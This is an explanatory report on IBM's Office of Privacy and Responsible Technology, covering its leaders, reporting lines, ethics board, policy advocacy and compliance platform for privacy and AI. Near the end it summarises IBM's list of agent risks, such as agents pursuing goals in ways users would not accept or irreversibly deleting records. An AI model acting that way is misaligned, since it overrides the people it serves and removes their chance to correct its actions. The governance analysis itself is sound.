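# IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology: Mandate, Structure and Reporting Lines

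## What the office does and who has led it

IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology oversees the company's rules on personal and confidential data and helps govern its use of artificial intelligence (AI). The office grew out of IBM's Chief Privacy Office. It shares the AI work with the Responsible Technology Board, an internal committee that has members from across the company and is separate from the board of directors. IBM called this committee the AI Ethics Board until at least November 2024.

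IBM has described the office's mandate in similar terms in the closing paragraphs of two case studies, which also promote IBM software. According to *Building trust in AI* (March 2024), the office "oversees the creation and administration of global IBM policies" on the protection and confidentiality of individual and business data. Together with the AI Ethics Board, it also "guides the governance and relevant decision-making processes" for AI ethics. According to *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* (2025), the office "oversees global policies for data protection and confidentiality" and works with the Responsible Technology Board to guide decisions on responsible AI.

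The 2025 text is shorter and omits two useful details. IBM no longer mentions the creation and administration of policies, so it is unclear whether the office writes the policies or supervises the people who do. IBM also dropped the phrase about individual and business data, which had made clear that the remit covers confidential commercial information as well as personal information. These cuts look more like copy-editing than a change of duties. In both versions, the office oversees privacy policy but only guides AI governance, a role it shares. Neither version gives the office the power to approve or refuse a project.

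The office also does work that those two sentences don't cover. It leads IBM's side of the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, a research partnership with the University of Notre Dame, according to *Reflecting on the Five-Year Anniversary of IBM's AI Ethics Board* (IBM, 2024), a paper issued under the office's name. It was also one of four groups that built the Integrated Governance Program, IBM's single compliance programme for privacy and AI. IBM gives no headcount or budget for the office in either case study, but it does give the size of the company the office has to cover. Christina Montgomery, who led the office until May 2025, told IBM's case-study writers in 2024 that the company operated in more than 170 countries through over 400 legal entities, with more than 250,000 employees, 13,000 suppliers and 150,000 business partners.

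### Privacy compliance and AI governance

A chief privacy officer is the executive accountable for how a company handles information about people. Harriet Pearson, the first to hold the post at IBM, told Chen and Sturdevant in *IBM Takes on Privacy* that the role was "ultimately responsible for having the right leadership policies in place" for data on employees and customers. She said it also involved keeping one strategy for technology across the company, including research and products. Montgomery, a later holder of the post, told Bryant in *IBM's CPO 'on the cutting edge' of technology in privacy*, an interview from about 2021, that she could spend a typical day on the core compliance programme or on a change in the law, such as China's new Personal Information Protection Law.

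Much of that compliance work comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. IBM explains on its privacy page that the law covers every organisation established in the European Economic Area. It also covers organisations elsewhere, including American companies, if they offer goods or services to people in the area or monitor their behaviour there.

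The law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. IBM is often a processor, because it runs systems for other companies. Article 28 requires the two parties to sign an agreement with specified contents, so IBM wrote a standard addendum that amends its existing client contracts. Sending data out of Europe can require further terms, called standard contractual clauses. When European, British and Swiss authorities approved new versions of these clauses, IBM had to replace the old ones in its contracts by 27 December 2022 for the European Economic Area, 31 December 2022 for Switzerland and 22 March 2024 for the United Kingdom. A company also has to keep records of what it does with personal data and answer people who ask to see, correct or delete theirs, so for a company of IBM's size, privacy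 compliance largely means knowing which systems hold what data, and under which contract.

The GDPR also requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors compliance and deals with regulators. The law defines that role, but each company decides what its chief privacy officer does. One person may hold both posts, but IBM has several data protection officers. According to IBM's *Your Additional Rights* (2025), members of the public can contact the officer for their jurisdiction through a web form.

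AI governance is not based on a single statute. IBM's *Accelerate Responsible AI with End to End AI Governance*, a slide deck for its governance software, defines it as "directing, monitoring and managing the AI activities of an organization". IBM's anniversary paper divides the work into organisational governance, which covers principles, limits on use, regulatory compliance and company culture, and technical governance, which covers the tools and processes that track an AI system from development through use.

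For a model that ranks job applicants, one of the uses that worried Montgomery, organisational governance means people decide whether the company should sell it at all, to whom, and on what conditions. Technical governance means engineers record the training data, test the rankings for bias and keep checking after release, because a model's performance can drift as the world changes. Privacy law applies to some of this because applications contain personal data, but a company could handle every application lawfully and still sell a model that ranks people unfairly. Montgomery described the extra question to Bryant as "not are we able to offer this, but should we deliver this".

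IBM's decision to give its privacy staff responsibility for AI was reasonable because the two fields require overlapping skills. The foreword to the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025) predicts that companies will borrow from privacy and cybersecurity risk management and add new methods for risks specific to AI.

### The chief privacy officers

IBM created the post of chief privacy officer in 2000. When it appointed Christina Peters in 2012, IBM called itself the first major corporation to have had such a post. On its privacy page, it now makes the safer claim that it was one of the first.

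When Chen and Sturdevant interviewed Pearson, she was also a vice president in human resources. A biography from her time at IBM, *Harriet Pearson*, gives her title as Vice President, Security Counsel & Chief Privacy Officer and says she had a global team of legal, data protection and technical staff. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, honoured her in 2026 for her career. IBM described Peters's responsibilities in almost the same words as Pearson's biography, including the references to 400,000 employees and thousands of clients, so the job seems to have changed little when Peters took over. Peters had practised law at IBM since 1996, first in Germany and then in the United States.

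Cristina Cabella succeeded Peters sometime before the GDPR applied. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) thought it notable that an American company had chosen someone based in Italy. Cabella had joined IBM in 1999 and become its European data privacy officer in 2005. She told the IAPP that GDPR projects took up about 80 percent of her time. She managed privacy lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic and could not yet say whether she would also be IBM's data protection officer. Peters moved to other data work in IBM's legal department, including data ethics, before the company had an AI ethics board.

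Montgomery took over in 2019. She had joined IBM in the 1990s as senior counsel and first dealt with privacy in the early 2000s as general counsel to what became the company's security business. IBM's short biography, *Christina Montgomery*, lists managing attorney, cybersecurity counsel and corporate secretary among her earlier posts. A corporate secretary organises the work of a company's board of directors and keeps its records. According to Worth's *Christina Montgomery*, she held that post for more than four years and came to know IBM's senior leaders well.

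That experience helps to explain why IBM chose Montgomery. She told Bryant that the privacy team had been "relatively small" and "compliance-focused" before the GDPR, and that IBM then wanted someone to formalise the privacy programme's governance so that it could work worldwide, to get an AI ethics board running, and to build close ties with business leaders. This is her own account, but the ethics board did begin work in 2019, and she chaired or co-chaired it until she left. She also spoke for IBM on AI regulation, most prominently before a United States Senate subcommittee in May 2023.

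### Changes of name and title

Montgomery called it "the chief privacy office" when speaking to Bryant, and IBM documents still used that name in 2023. IBM was using the new name, the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, by March 2024, when it published its first case study on the office. IBM therefore changed the name in 2023 or the first weeks of 2024.

Later documents can mislead on this point because their writers apply the new name to earlier years. *Anaysha Parker, AIGP*, an IAPP profile of one of the office's managers, says that Parker joined the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology in 2020. In its 2025 case study, IBM likewise uses the present name when it describes the office launching a software platform in 2022. IBM also uses the name loosely, writing "Office for Responsible Tech and Privacy" in an undated job advertisement.

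Montgomery's title changed twice.

| Title at IBM | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Vice President and Chief Privacy Officer | Worth; Bryant, about 2021 |
| Vice President and Chief Privacy & Trust Officer | IBM, March 2024; IBM, November 2024 |
| Vice President and Chief Privacy & Responsible Technology Officer | National Association of Corporate Directors, May 2025 |

The last title in the table comes from *Christina Montgomery*, a notice by the directors' association NACD. Montgomery can have held it for only about six months, since IBM was still using "Privacy & Trust" in November 2024. IBM never updated its own biography of her to show the change. According to the notice, she was also acting head of IBM's global government and regulatory affairs for a time, which put her in charge of both the company's privacy programme and its lobbying on technology law.

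### After Montgomery

Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) first reported on 13 May that General Motors had hired Montgomery as its chief privacy and trust officer. An IBM spokesman confirmed that she had left but declined to discuss whether the company planned to replace her. Her duties at GM resemble her old ones and include data and AI governance, according to NACD.

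Many online biographies still place Christina Montgomery at IBM, so a search for the company's head of privacy is likely to return her name first. Tapestry Networks' *Christina Montgomery* describes her in the present tense as overseeing IBM's privacy and AI programme, and GRC World Forums, an events company, still lists the first of her three titles.

IBM does not appear to have publicly named a successor. As of August 2026, its privacy page does not name a chief privacy officer, although the company still says there that it was early to appoint one. On its responsible technology page, as of July 2026, IBM lists Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi as co-chairs of the Responsible Technology Board but mentions neither a chief privacy officer nor the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. IBM's statement on privacy rights, in force since October 2025, refers to data protection officers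 without naming any.

Job advertisements do not settle the matter either. In April 2026 IBM advertised for someone to run the Board's operations, but the advertisement, *Governance and Enablement Officer* (2026), did not say whether the post belonged to the office. IBM's *Senior Attorney, Privacy + AI*, which shows no year, is for a post on a "global Privacy + AI legal team" that advises on data protection and AI law and works with product developers.

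The IAPP's programme for a 2026 conference listed Katherine Fick as IBM's Associate General Counsel, Privacy and AI. It listed speakers from Bank of America and The New York Times as chief privacy officers, so Fick may not hold that title. Informa Connect's *Moya Novella*, a speaker profile for a Brussels forum in September 2026, describes Novella as Global Privacy and AI Counsel who takes part in IBM's advocacy on new regulation.

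IBM may have divided Montgomery's job, leaving privacy law with an associate general counsel and the ethics board with its co-chairs. The titles are equally consistent with a successor whom IBM has not publicized, or with a vacancy.

The office continued after she left, at least for a while. Brown still used its full name in a September 2025 article for IBM, *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program*. No later dated document confirms that the name is still in use in late 2026.

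The most visible manager since Montgomery left is Lee Cox, who runs integrated governance, the programme that handles privacy and AI compliance together. In March 2024 IBM placed him within the office as Vice President of Integrated Governance, Services, and Research. By 2025 he was Vice President for Integrated Governance and Market Readiness, a title that suggests a closer link to what IBM sells. Parker is a senior programme manager in the same area and, according to the IAPP, a global lead for privacy and AI governance in the office.

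Two technical executives also speak for the programme, though IBM does not say that either belongs to the office. Neera Mathur, whom Brown quotes at length, is chief technology officer for trusted data and privacy engineering. Steven Eliuk, chief technology officer for data, AI and governance, told IBM's case-study writers about combining the separate procurement, research and development routes by which data entered the company.

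## Whom the office answers to and who decides

The office's staff very probably report, through their managers, to IBM's chief legal officer. Decisions on AI ethics follow a separate governance line, from representatives in the business units to the Responsible Technology Board and then to a committee of senior executives. The two lines are easy to confuse because Montgomery was part of both until 2025, as head of the office and co-chair of the Board.

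### The management line

IBM does not appear to have published who its privacy chief reports to. The best evidence is the general counsel's remit. According to the American Law Institute's *Michelle Browdy*, Browdy became general counsel on 1 January 2015, reported to the chief executive and was responsible for IBM's "global legal, security, privacy and compliance activities and policies". She also oversaw government and regulatory affairs. The biography dates from Ginni Rometty's time as chief executive, which ended in 2020, so it covers only the start of Montgomery's tenure.

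Anne Robinson succeeded Browdy on 1 July 2024, with the title of chief legal officer. Global Legal Post's *IBM taps Vanguard for next legal chief* gives her remit as all legal, regulatory and compliance matters, without mentioning privacy. Robinson told Saluja (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the GC role*, that her division, Legal and Regulatory Affairs, has central experts in "corporate, regulatory, compliance, AI governance and public policy", and other lawyers who work alongside the business units. IBM's advertisement for a lawyer in Beijing, *Counsel* (2026), lists data privacy among the division's concerns. Fick, an associate general counsel, leads the company's privacy and AI lawyers worldwide, according to CES's *Katherine Fick*.

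Montgomery therefore probably answered to Browdy and then to Robinson, though there may have been someone in between. One candidate is the chief trust and compliance officer, a post IBM mentioned in its 2025 filings. IBM does not say whether that officer supervises privacy.

IBM's binding corporate rules are internal commitments, approved by European regulators, that allow it to send personal data from Europe to its own companies elsewhere. The European Data Protection Board's register entry, *International Business Machines Corporation (IBM)* (2017), lists them under the Dutch authority. In its public summary of the rules, IBM (2021) says customers can take a complaint to the Chief Privacy Office if customer support does not resolve it in a reasonable time. The office should then reply in writing within 12 weeks, with its conclusions and any proposed remedy.

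The summary does not cover the office's place in IBM's hierarchy, and IBM supplies the full rules only on request. According to the summary, complainants outside the company can challenge the office's answers through their data protection authority or in court. IBM's subsidiary IBM International Group B.V. is responsible for remedying breaches by IBM companies outside the European Economic Area.

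### The governance line

In a late 2023 article, Montgomery and Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, described four groups that govern AI. Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* added detail from a case study by the research firm Gartner. Both articles appeared on IBM's website.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Advisory Committee | Senior global leaders | IBM's strategy and its tolerance for risk; oversees the Board |
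| Responsible Technology Board (then the AI Ethics Board) | Executives and specialists from across the company | Ethics policy, higher-risk cases and uses that need its approval |
| Focal points | Trained representatives of the business units | Low-risk cases |
| Advocacy network | Employees who promote the principles in their own teams | Nothing |

According to Reed, the executives on the Policy Advisory Committee set IBM's objectives on regulation and public policy as well as its strategy on privacy, data and technology ethics. They therefore decide both what IBM wants from lawmakers and how much ethical risk it will accept. IBM does not name them in these accounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the chief legal officer is a member or how many members run product divisions. IBM also does not explain whether the committee can overturn the Board's decisions or whether a business unit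 can appeal to it. IBM's current page on responsible technology does not mention the committee.

More is public about the Board's members. In its anniversary paper of November 2024, IBM quoted six of them besides the co-chairs:

- Kitty Chaney Reed, chief leadership, culture and inclusion officer
- Justina Nixon-Saintil, chief impact officer
- Roslyn Docktor, who worked on technology and science policy
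- Kush Varshney, a researcher
- Ritika Gunnar, who managed data and AI software products
- Christina Shim, chief sustainability officer

With Gunnar there, the Board had someone who knew what the products did, but also someone whose own business its decisions could slow down.

The Board has some power, since Reed mentions a list of uses that need its approval. Its best-known case is IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Board was "central in IBM's decision to sunset" its general-purpose facial recognition and analysis products. She cited the technology's risks and the public debate about its use, but did not say whether the Board made the decision or advised the people who did.

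A focal point is the person in a business unit who first assesses ethical concerns about a project and passes hard cases to the Board. Focal points represent the units whose projects they assess, so they know the work and can deal with small matters quickly, but they may find it awkward to hold up their colleagues.

IBM's *Cloud AI and Data Privacy Focal Point Specialist*, an undated job advertisement for a post in Austin, Texas, describes some of the work in the cloud business. The specialist assesses risks, helps to write privacy and AI policies and answers people who ask about their personal data. Applicants need at least two years' experience in a law firm or an in-house legal team. IBM's 2024 paper listed "Privacy and AI Leads" in each unit separately from the focal points, but in the cloud business IBM seems to have wanted one person to do much of both jobs. The advertised duties are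 mostly legal compliance, and the advertisement does not mention the Board.

The advocacy network has no formal power. Some of its members come from IBM's employee-led groups, whose views help inform the Board's positions. One member is an IBM lawyer who also teaches a law school course on AI, according to PLI's *Diana G. Santos*.

The office acted as a secretariat. Montgomery and Rossi wrote in their article for IBM that an AI Ethics Project Office within the Chief Privacy Office served as a liaison between the four groups, helped set the Board's agendas, and kept members up to date on the industry and on company strategy. According to the IAPP, the office's Anaysha Parker led development of the process for reviewing uses of AI. The people who draft the agenda and design the assessment have considerable influence over a committee's decisions, even if they have no vote.

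### The Responsible Technology Board and its co-chairs

IBM renamed the AI Ethics Board in late 2024 or 2025, and now uses the new name even when writing about 2019, when the Board received its mandate.

The Board's work had extended beyond AI for years before it took a new name that suggests a wider remit. In 2024 IBM described the Board's field as AI "and other technologies", and staff who supported the Board before 2023 were already helping to write policy on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence the nervous system. IBM now gives quantum computing as an example of the technologies the Board covers.

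IBM also describes the Board's mission differently now. In 2024 the mission was to provide "governance and decision-making". IBM now describes it as providing governance, standards and the "practical application of principles", and helping IBM's teams act with confidence and speed. The Board has probably kept its powers, because IBM still writes elsewhere that the Board "oversees governance and decision-making" on emerging technologies, though the new wording could suggest a more advisory role.

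The change of co-chairs matters more. Montgomery and Rossi had led the Board together since 2019, according to 3BL Media, so one chair came from the privacy office and the other from IBM's research division. Rossi now shares the role with Betsy Greytok. According to her online CV, Greytok has been IBM's associate general counsel for responsible technology since April 2025, the month before Montgomery's departure became public.

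The fullest description of the post is Greytok's own CV. She oversees IBM's policies on data and model governance and directs its reviews of technology ethics and regulatory compliance. She was previously vice president for ethics and policy, from June 2020 to January 2023, a role that DataEthics4All places in the Chief Privacy Office. In that role she led the effort to set up the AI Ethics Project Office. For the next two years she was the lawyer for IBM's foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which it builds products, and worked on contracts, intellectual property and risk.

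Her appointment makes it more likely that IBM divided Montgomery's job, giving the ethics reviews to Greytok and privacy law to Fick. IBM does not say whether either works in the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

The Board itself may have changed less than the titles suggest. The legal department still supplies one co-chair and the research division the other, and Greytok has more experience of the Board's daily work than most possible successors would have had. The change may have weakened the privacy programme more, because when Montgomery was co-chair, the executive accountable for personal data helped to lead every discussion of a contested AI project. A privacy lawyer who objects to a project now may have to persuade a colleague who runs the reviews. If they disagree, someone senior to both has to decide, probably Robinson, judging by the management line.

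### Government affairs and the Senate testimony

IBM's privacy chiefs have long worked on public policy. As privacy chief, Christina Peters led the company's work with governments and industry groups on privacy and data security, according to IAPP's *Christina Peters*. Montgomery extended this work to AI, and on 16 May 2023 she testified before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

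Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, an approach IBM calls precision regulation. She compared AI to a wrench that can assemble a desk or an airplane, where the rules for each product depend on its use and not on the wrench. Under her proposal, the law would define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and developers would have to disclose technical information about their models and training data. For higher-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the effects on the public and test for bias. She opposed the six-month pause in AI development that some were then calling for, and said it would be "a serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications.

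She also said that companies active in AI should have, or be required to have, a lead official for AI ethics and an ethics board or something similar. IBM already had both and sells general-purpose AI tools to other businesses, so her proposals suited the company, though they would also have placed duties on it. Senators were hearing about IBM's internal controls from the person who ran them, in testimony that also argued for IBM's preferred law, though this doesn't make her proposals wrong.

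Montgomery's two roles became even more closely linked when she served as acting head of government and regulatory affairs. According to The Org, a website that lists companies' staff, in that role she led a global team working on digital trade, technology regulation and preparing workers for AI.

It is unclear which part of IBM that team now belongs to. In February 2026 Robinson spoke to Saluja of "our GRA team" (government and regulatory affairs) and listed public policy as one of her division's fields. She said the team does not draft regulations but gives policymakers IBM's perspective. By July 2026, however, Jonathan Adashek had become chief global affairs officer. According to IBM's *Jonathan H. Adashek*, he oversees "public affairs", communications and corporate social responsibility, and leads efforts to advance the company's priorities in AI and digital sovereignty.

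Adashek's title is new. Page's *Jonathan H. Adashek* (2026), a speaker biography from an association of communications executives, still lists him as head of marketing and communications. IBM may have moved government affairs to him when it created the post, but "public affairs" can also mean publicity and relations with local communities, and his IBM biography does not mention government and regulatory affairs. Robinson's statement is the most recent clear one, and it places the team in the legal division.

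### Oversight by the directors

IBM's board of directors is above both lines. IBM told investors in its *Proxy Statement* (2026), which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, that the directors actively oversee its efforts on responsible business, including AI. They receive regular reports from senior managers and risk specialists. Twelve of the 13 nominees for election in 2026 were independent of the company, and IBM listed innovation and emerging technologies among the top skills of 11 of the nominees.

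It is less clear how the directors divide this work. IBM's *Committees of the board*, which reflects the 2025 proxy statement, does not list AI or privacy by name among any committee's main duties, though the committees' charters set out their duties more fully. Two committees have related duties. The Audit Committee receives reports on cybersecurity and regularly meets senior managers in private, including the chief trust and compliance officer. The Directors and Corporate Governance Committee oversees policy on corporate social responsibility and considers shareholders' proposals on social issues. IBM does not mention private meetings with a privacy chief or with the co-chairs of the Responsible Technology Board.

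In April 2026, shareholders had a chance to ask IBM for a report on how it removes bias from its AI models. Boardroom Alpha names the National Center for Public Policy Research as the proponent. The group was worried about overcorrection. Its proposal, given in PRI's *Report on AI bias at INTERNATIONAL BUSINESS MACHINES (IBM) CORPORATION*, asked IBM to assess the risk that trying to avoid "disparate impact" would make the models' outputs less accurate and less trusted. Disparate impact is a legal term for a practice that appears neutral but falls more heavily on one group than another.

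The directors recommended voting against the proposal. IBM replied that most of the information was already public, so a report would add nothing meaningful and would divert management's attention. It also argued that it supplies tools for dealing with bias and building blocks that clients use to make their own AI systems. This fairly describes much of IBM's business, but it shifts attention from IBM's own models to what clients do with them.

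According to IBM's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the proposal received 14.2 million votes, or 2.4 percent, against 565.5 million. At the same meeting, 37.3 percent supported a proposal to let shareholders act by written consent, so many investors were willing to vote against the directors' advice but showed little interest in the proposed report. The result is weak evidence that they were satisfied with IBM's governance of AI, because the proposal approached the subject from one contested angle. Investors had asked IBM about responsible AI during the year, with a strong focus on what AI would mean for its workforce.

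### Whether the legal department is the right place

The main argument for putting such an office under the chief legal officer is authority. Browdy answered directly to the chief executive and was responsible for privacy, security and compliance, so a concern about a product could reach the chief executive quickly. A free-standing ethics office might have more freedom to object but nobody senior to act on its objections. Lawyers also learn about projects early. Robinson told Saluja that having lawyers work with the business units means her division is involved "early, not after the fact". Products are easier to change at that stage. And as governments pass laws on AI, more of the questions that reach the Board have a legal answer.

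The case against having lawyers decide starts with the fact that their client is the company. Greytok lists work to "protect company interests" among her present duties, and IBM uses nearly the same phrase in its advertisement for the Beijing post. Any in-house lawyer could properly say this. But Montgomery judged a project by whether IBM should offer it, even if the law allowed it. Legal training is better suited to finding liability than to weighing harms nobody could sue over.

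IBM's leaders also prefer to present governance as helping the business. Robinson wants her division to be seen as enabling growth and not merely as a "risk gatekeeper". On IBM's responsible technology page, Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which allow the driver to go faster. Product teams may be more willing to listen to staff who think this way. But governance also has to be able to stop products, and facial recognition is the only case in these accounts where IBM gave up a product line after the Board's involvement.

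Under the EU's GDPR, a data protection officer reports to the highest level of management, takes no instructions on how to do the job and cannot be dismissed for doing it. The GDPR does not give these protections to a chief privacy officer or to the members of an ethics board.

IBM has some internal safeguards. Rossi comes from the research division, the Board's members come from many departments, and the Policy Advisory Committee may include executives who could overrule the lawyers. But all the members IBM has named are its employees, so their careers depend on the company whose projects they judge.

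On balance, the legal department is a sensible place to put privacy compliance, which mostly involves applying the law, but it is less suited to deciding whether to sell a lawful product. A company that copies IBM's structure could reduce this problem by giving the co-chairs of its ethics board the same private access to independent directors that IBM's chief trust and compliance officer has.

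## How IBM extended its privacy programme to AI

IBM built its AI governance on the records, staff and software it had put in place for the GDPR. In late 2022 the office extended its privacy inventory to cover AI systems. By March 2024 IBM had combined privacy, AI, ethics reviews and data clearance into one programme. Data clearance is IBM's review of a data set before anyone may use it to train or adapt a model.

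### From regional programmes to a common framework

Before the GDPR, IBM handled privacy law mostly region by region. Cox told IBM's case-study writers in 2024 that the regional programmes "got the job done" but would have needed a fair amount of work to meet new demands. The Chief Privacy Office and the Global Chief Data Office, which manages the company's own data, therefore ran a three-year programme to prepare for the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. IBM says in a case study on the programme that it mobilised "thousands of resources", presumably people, from across the company.

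The programme gave IBM a shared vocabulary and set of controls. Experts from the two offices spent more than 12 months on a Personal Information Taxonomy, which defines over 150 types of data. With it, IBM can tell that a "staff number" in one system and an "employee ID" in another are the same kind of information. IBM then wrote an Enterprise Privacy Baseline, which combines the privacy requirements of all the countries where IBM operates into one set of control points. For each new law, the lawyers can look for requirements that the Baseline does not already cover.

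IBM also appointed a privacy lead in each business unit and built PIMS, which then stood for Privacy Information Management System. On an undated page, IBM describes PIMS as "a custom-built application" that held contact details and inventory entries for every data asset and business process involving personal information.

### Adding AI

In late 2022, the office upgraded PIMS with two IBM products: OpenPages, which runs compliance workflows, and Knowledge Catalog, which stores descriptions of data. PIMS became the Privacy and AI Management System. IBM's 2025 case study says the office "launched" PIMS in 2022, but "upgraded", the word IBM used in 2024, is more accurate.

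IBM extended its privacy programme to hiring software early on. This was a sensible place to begin, because the privacy staff would have had to review recruitment tools anyway. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools that employers use to choose candidates. IBM (2023) described how the Chief Privacy Office combined that law, the company's own directives and several outside standards into a single workflow for the people who run its human resources systems.

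The Responsible Technology Board's work was still separate from PIMS. IBM created the Integrated Governance Program (IGP) to bring the two together, with PIMS as the platform. IBM does not say when the programme began, but it described it in March 2024 and still names it on its responsible technology page in 2026. Much of the AI work has a counterpart in the older privacy programme.

| Privacy programme | AI governance |
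|---|---|
| Inventory of processes and data assets that involve personal information | Inventory of AI and other algorithmic systems |
| Privacy lead in each business unit | AI lead in each business unit |
| Enterprise Privacy Baseline | AI Baseline |
| Records of processing, which the GDPR requires | Factsheets on how a model was trained and what it is for |

The AI Baseline is a common set of principles that IBM draws from regulations and voluntary commitments, with help from the Board. IBM has made several such commitments, including the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) sets out how the company's governance matches the Seoul commitments. IBM does not appear to have published the Baseline, so it is unclear whether the Baseline includes them.

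A baseline saves the most work where laws have similar requirements, such as documentation. It saves less where they conflict, because the company must apply the strictest rule everywhere or keep local exceptions. Brown concedes that AI principles have converged around the world while policy is "diverging fast". The shared principles may therefore be easier to handle than the differing policies.

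### How the platform works

If a business unit wants to start using a model that screens job applicants, for example, PIMS registers the model in the company-wide inventory, where each system has a responsible owner. The owner is accountable for the model's compliance and operation, and should get assurance from the technical lead that the model meets the requirements.

PIMS and the connected tools then collect metadata about the model and its data, including the model's purpose, the data behind it, the results of bias tests before release and its performance afterwards. Software captures some of this during development, and owners supply the rest. A tool called AI Factsheets turns the metadata into a document for compliance and audit teams.

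When a law passes, staff can import its requirements into the system as rules and compare them with the catalogue. If the hiring model lacks a test that the law requires, PIMS sends the model's owner a remediation task. Staff can check the document trail to see that the owner did the work, and managers follow progress on dashboards. Once the model is live, other software monitors it for bias and drift.

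Data owners see their tasks but not the laws behind them. "We mask that complexity," Cox said. Mathur told Brown that her highest priority was "reducing compliance fatigue", because data owners have other jobs and cannot read hundreds of regulations. Masking the complexity helps them, but it makes IBM depend on whoever translates the law into rules. If a lawyer reads a requirement too narrowly, PIMS will miss the same gap in every system, and owners are unlikely to notice.

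IBM calls this approach continuous compliance. The company keeps its inventory and controls up to date and checks them against each new law, instead of starting a separate project every time. In IBM's *International Privacy Day*, an article from early 2022, Montgomery explained that this had become necessary because companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR, while China announced its privacy law in August 2021 and it took effect that November.

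Montgomery wrote that IBM was working towards continuous compliance. By November 2024, IBM was saying that the IGP had allowed it to move to this model. One check would be to measure how long gaps stay open after the platform finds them, but IBM has not reported that in any of these accounts.

### Who built the programme

The office developed the IGP with the Chief Data Office, the legal regulatory team and the Responsible Technology Board. The Chief Data Office did some of the groundwork. Bhandari (2021), who led it, wrote that his team had led IBM to GDPR compliance and was building "a unified, automated engine" for privacy rules. Although the privacy office shares credit for the platform, the case studies promoting it carry that office's name.

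Mathur said the groups held joint design sessions from the start. "It didn't start off all rosy," she told Brown, but the teams learned to trust each other. She also said IBM had made many decisions that failed quickly and had to be reversed. Cox's main design advice was to build in modules, because a programme that only adds layers ends up "extending silos".

Cox said IBM should have given senior executives "an absolutely understandable business case" earlier, and might then have been further along. Executives had not needed much persuading about the GDPR, because it came with what Cox called "an absolute deadline". IBM started its AI work before most of the laws existed, so executives had to fund it while its legal benefit was still uncertain. A company building such an office now may find the case easier to make, but it would do well to settle the funding before designing the software.

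Neither executive told Brown which decisions IBM reversed or what the mistakes cost. Those details would be more useful to another company than the general advice to be agile.

### IBM's figures

In March 2024 IBM said PIMS was managing more than 5,500 applications and business processes. This shows that the platform was in wide use, but IBM does not say how many of the entries involve AI. The figure is also not clear evidence of growth, because IBM's earlier privacy case study counted over 6,000 internal processing activities and assets. The categories may differ, so the two numbers do not prove that the inventory shrank, but most of the 5,500 entries could have come from the privacy programme.

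Cox said that IBM needed about 12 months to set up its governance model for the GDPR and a way to track compliance. With PIMS, the time needed to launch a company-wide compliance programme was "sometimes as short as six weeks". The two figures are not directly comparable, so they do not establish a reduction of almost nine-tenths.

IBM's later project reused work from its GDPR project, for which it had to find its systems, identify their owners and agree on what to call the data. It had also bought automation it could reuse. According to Computer Weekly's *IBM's investment in automation pays off in GDPR's first year*, Cabella credited machine learning tools acquired for IBM's readiness programme with speeding up the collection of compliance information. Cox gave much the same explanation for the six weeks, saying "The information's already there."

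The 12 months also cover only part of the GDPR work. The full programme lasted three years, and the taxonomy alone took over a year. The six weeks cover only the launch of a programme. Owners still have to complete their remediation tasks afterwards, and IBM does not say how long that takes. Six weeks is the best result, not the average, and IBM does not name the law or standard involved, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was as demanding as the GDPR.

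Much of the saving probably came before the 2022 upgrade. IBM had already reported that it prepared for the California Consumer Privacy Act in "just a fraction of the time and effort" that the GDPR had required, and it credited the taxonomy, the Baseline and the original PIMS. The slow work of listing systems and defining terms seems to have produced a large part of the saving, and a company that buys OpenPages will still have to do that work.

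Cox also said that PIMS had saved "thousands of hours of effort" across IBM. Even 10,000 hours would be less than two hours for each application or process, a useful but modest saving for a company of IBM's size.

### What privacy methods miss

Privacy staff know how to inventory a company's systems, make someone responsible for each and assess its risks before it goes live. The GDPR requires such an assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. These skills are also useful for governing AI, and a company with no inventory of its systems would struggle to govern either AI or its use of personal data.

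But these methods describe a system at a particular time, so even an accurate inventory entry would not reveal a later change in a model's behaviour. Matt Lyteson, an IBM chief information officer responsible for its internal technology platforms, said in Stack Overflow's *Scaling enterprise AI* (2026) that his teams had released AI agents that, a week later, were "producing different results than you initially tested for".

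Privacy methods also start from personal data, and many failures of AI involve none. IBM's *AI agents* (2025), a paper by the AI Ethics Board, lists 13 risks that agents create or make worse. The Board defines an agent as a system that can decide which actions to perform and carry them out. Only two of the 13 risks are listed under privacy and intellectual property, and the paper mentions personal information among the possible effects of two others. The rest include agents pursuing a goal in ways their users would not accept, calling the wrong software tool, or repeating a useless action until they exhaust the computing budget.

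Agents also weaken the privacy methods that do carry over. An inventory entry depends on the company knowing what the system consists of, but an agent may choose its tools, data sources and even other agents while it is working. The Board warned that there may not be enough information to tell whether the whole system complies with the law. Naming an owner is also harder, because the parts can come from different vendors. An impact assessment depends on staff listing the likely uses in advance, but an agent may do something nobody foresaw, such as deleting records, and that may be impossible to undo.

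The volume is another difficulty. According to the same paper, IBM's AskHR assistant, which uses agents to answer employees' questions, resolves about 10.1 million interactions a year. That is nearly 28,000 a day, so people can check only a sample.

### What IBM has added for agents

The Board's paper, published in March 2025, lists risks in detail, but its paragraph on the IGP repeats the general description of the programme and does not mention agents. A presentation by Dalen (2025), in *Agentic AI*, includes slides that carry the office's name and add "unsupervised autonomy" and "infinite feedback loops" to the list. By then the office had clearly recognised the problem.

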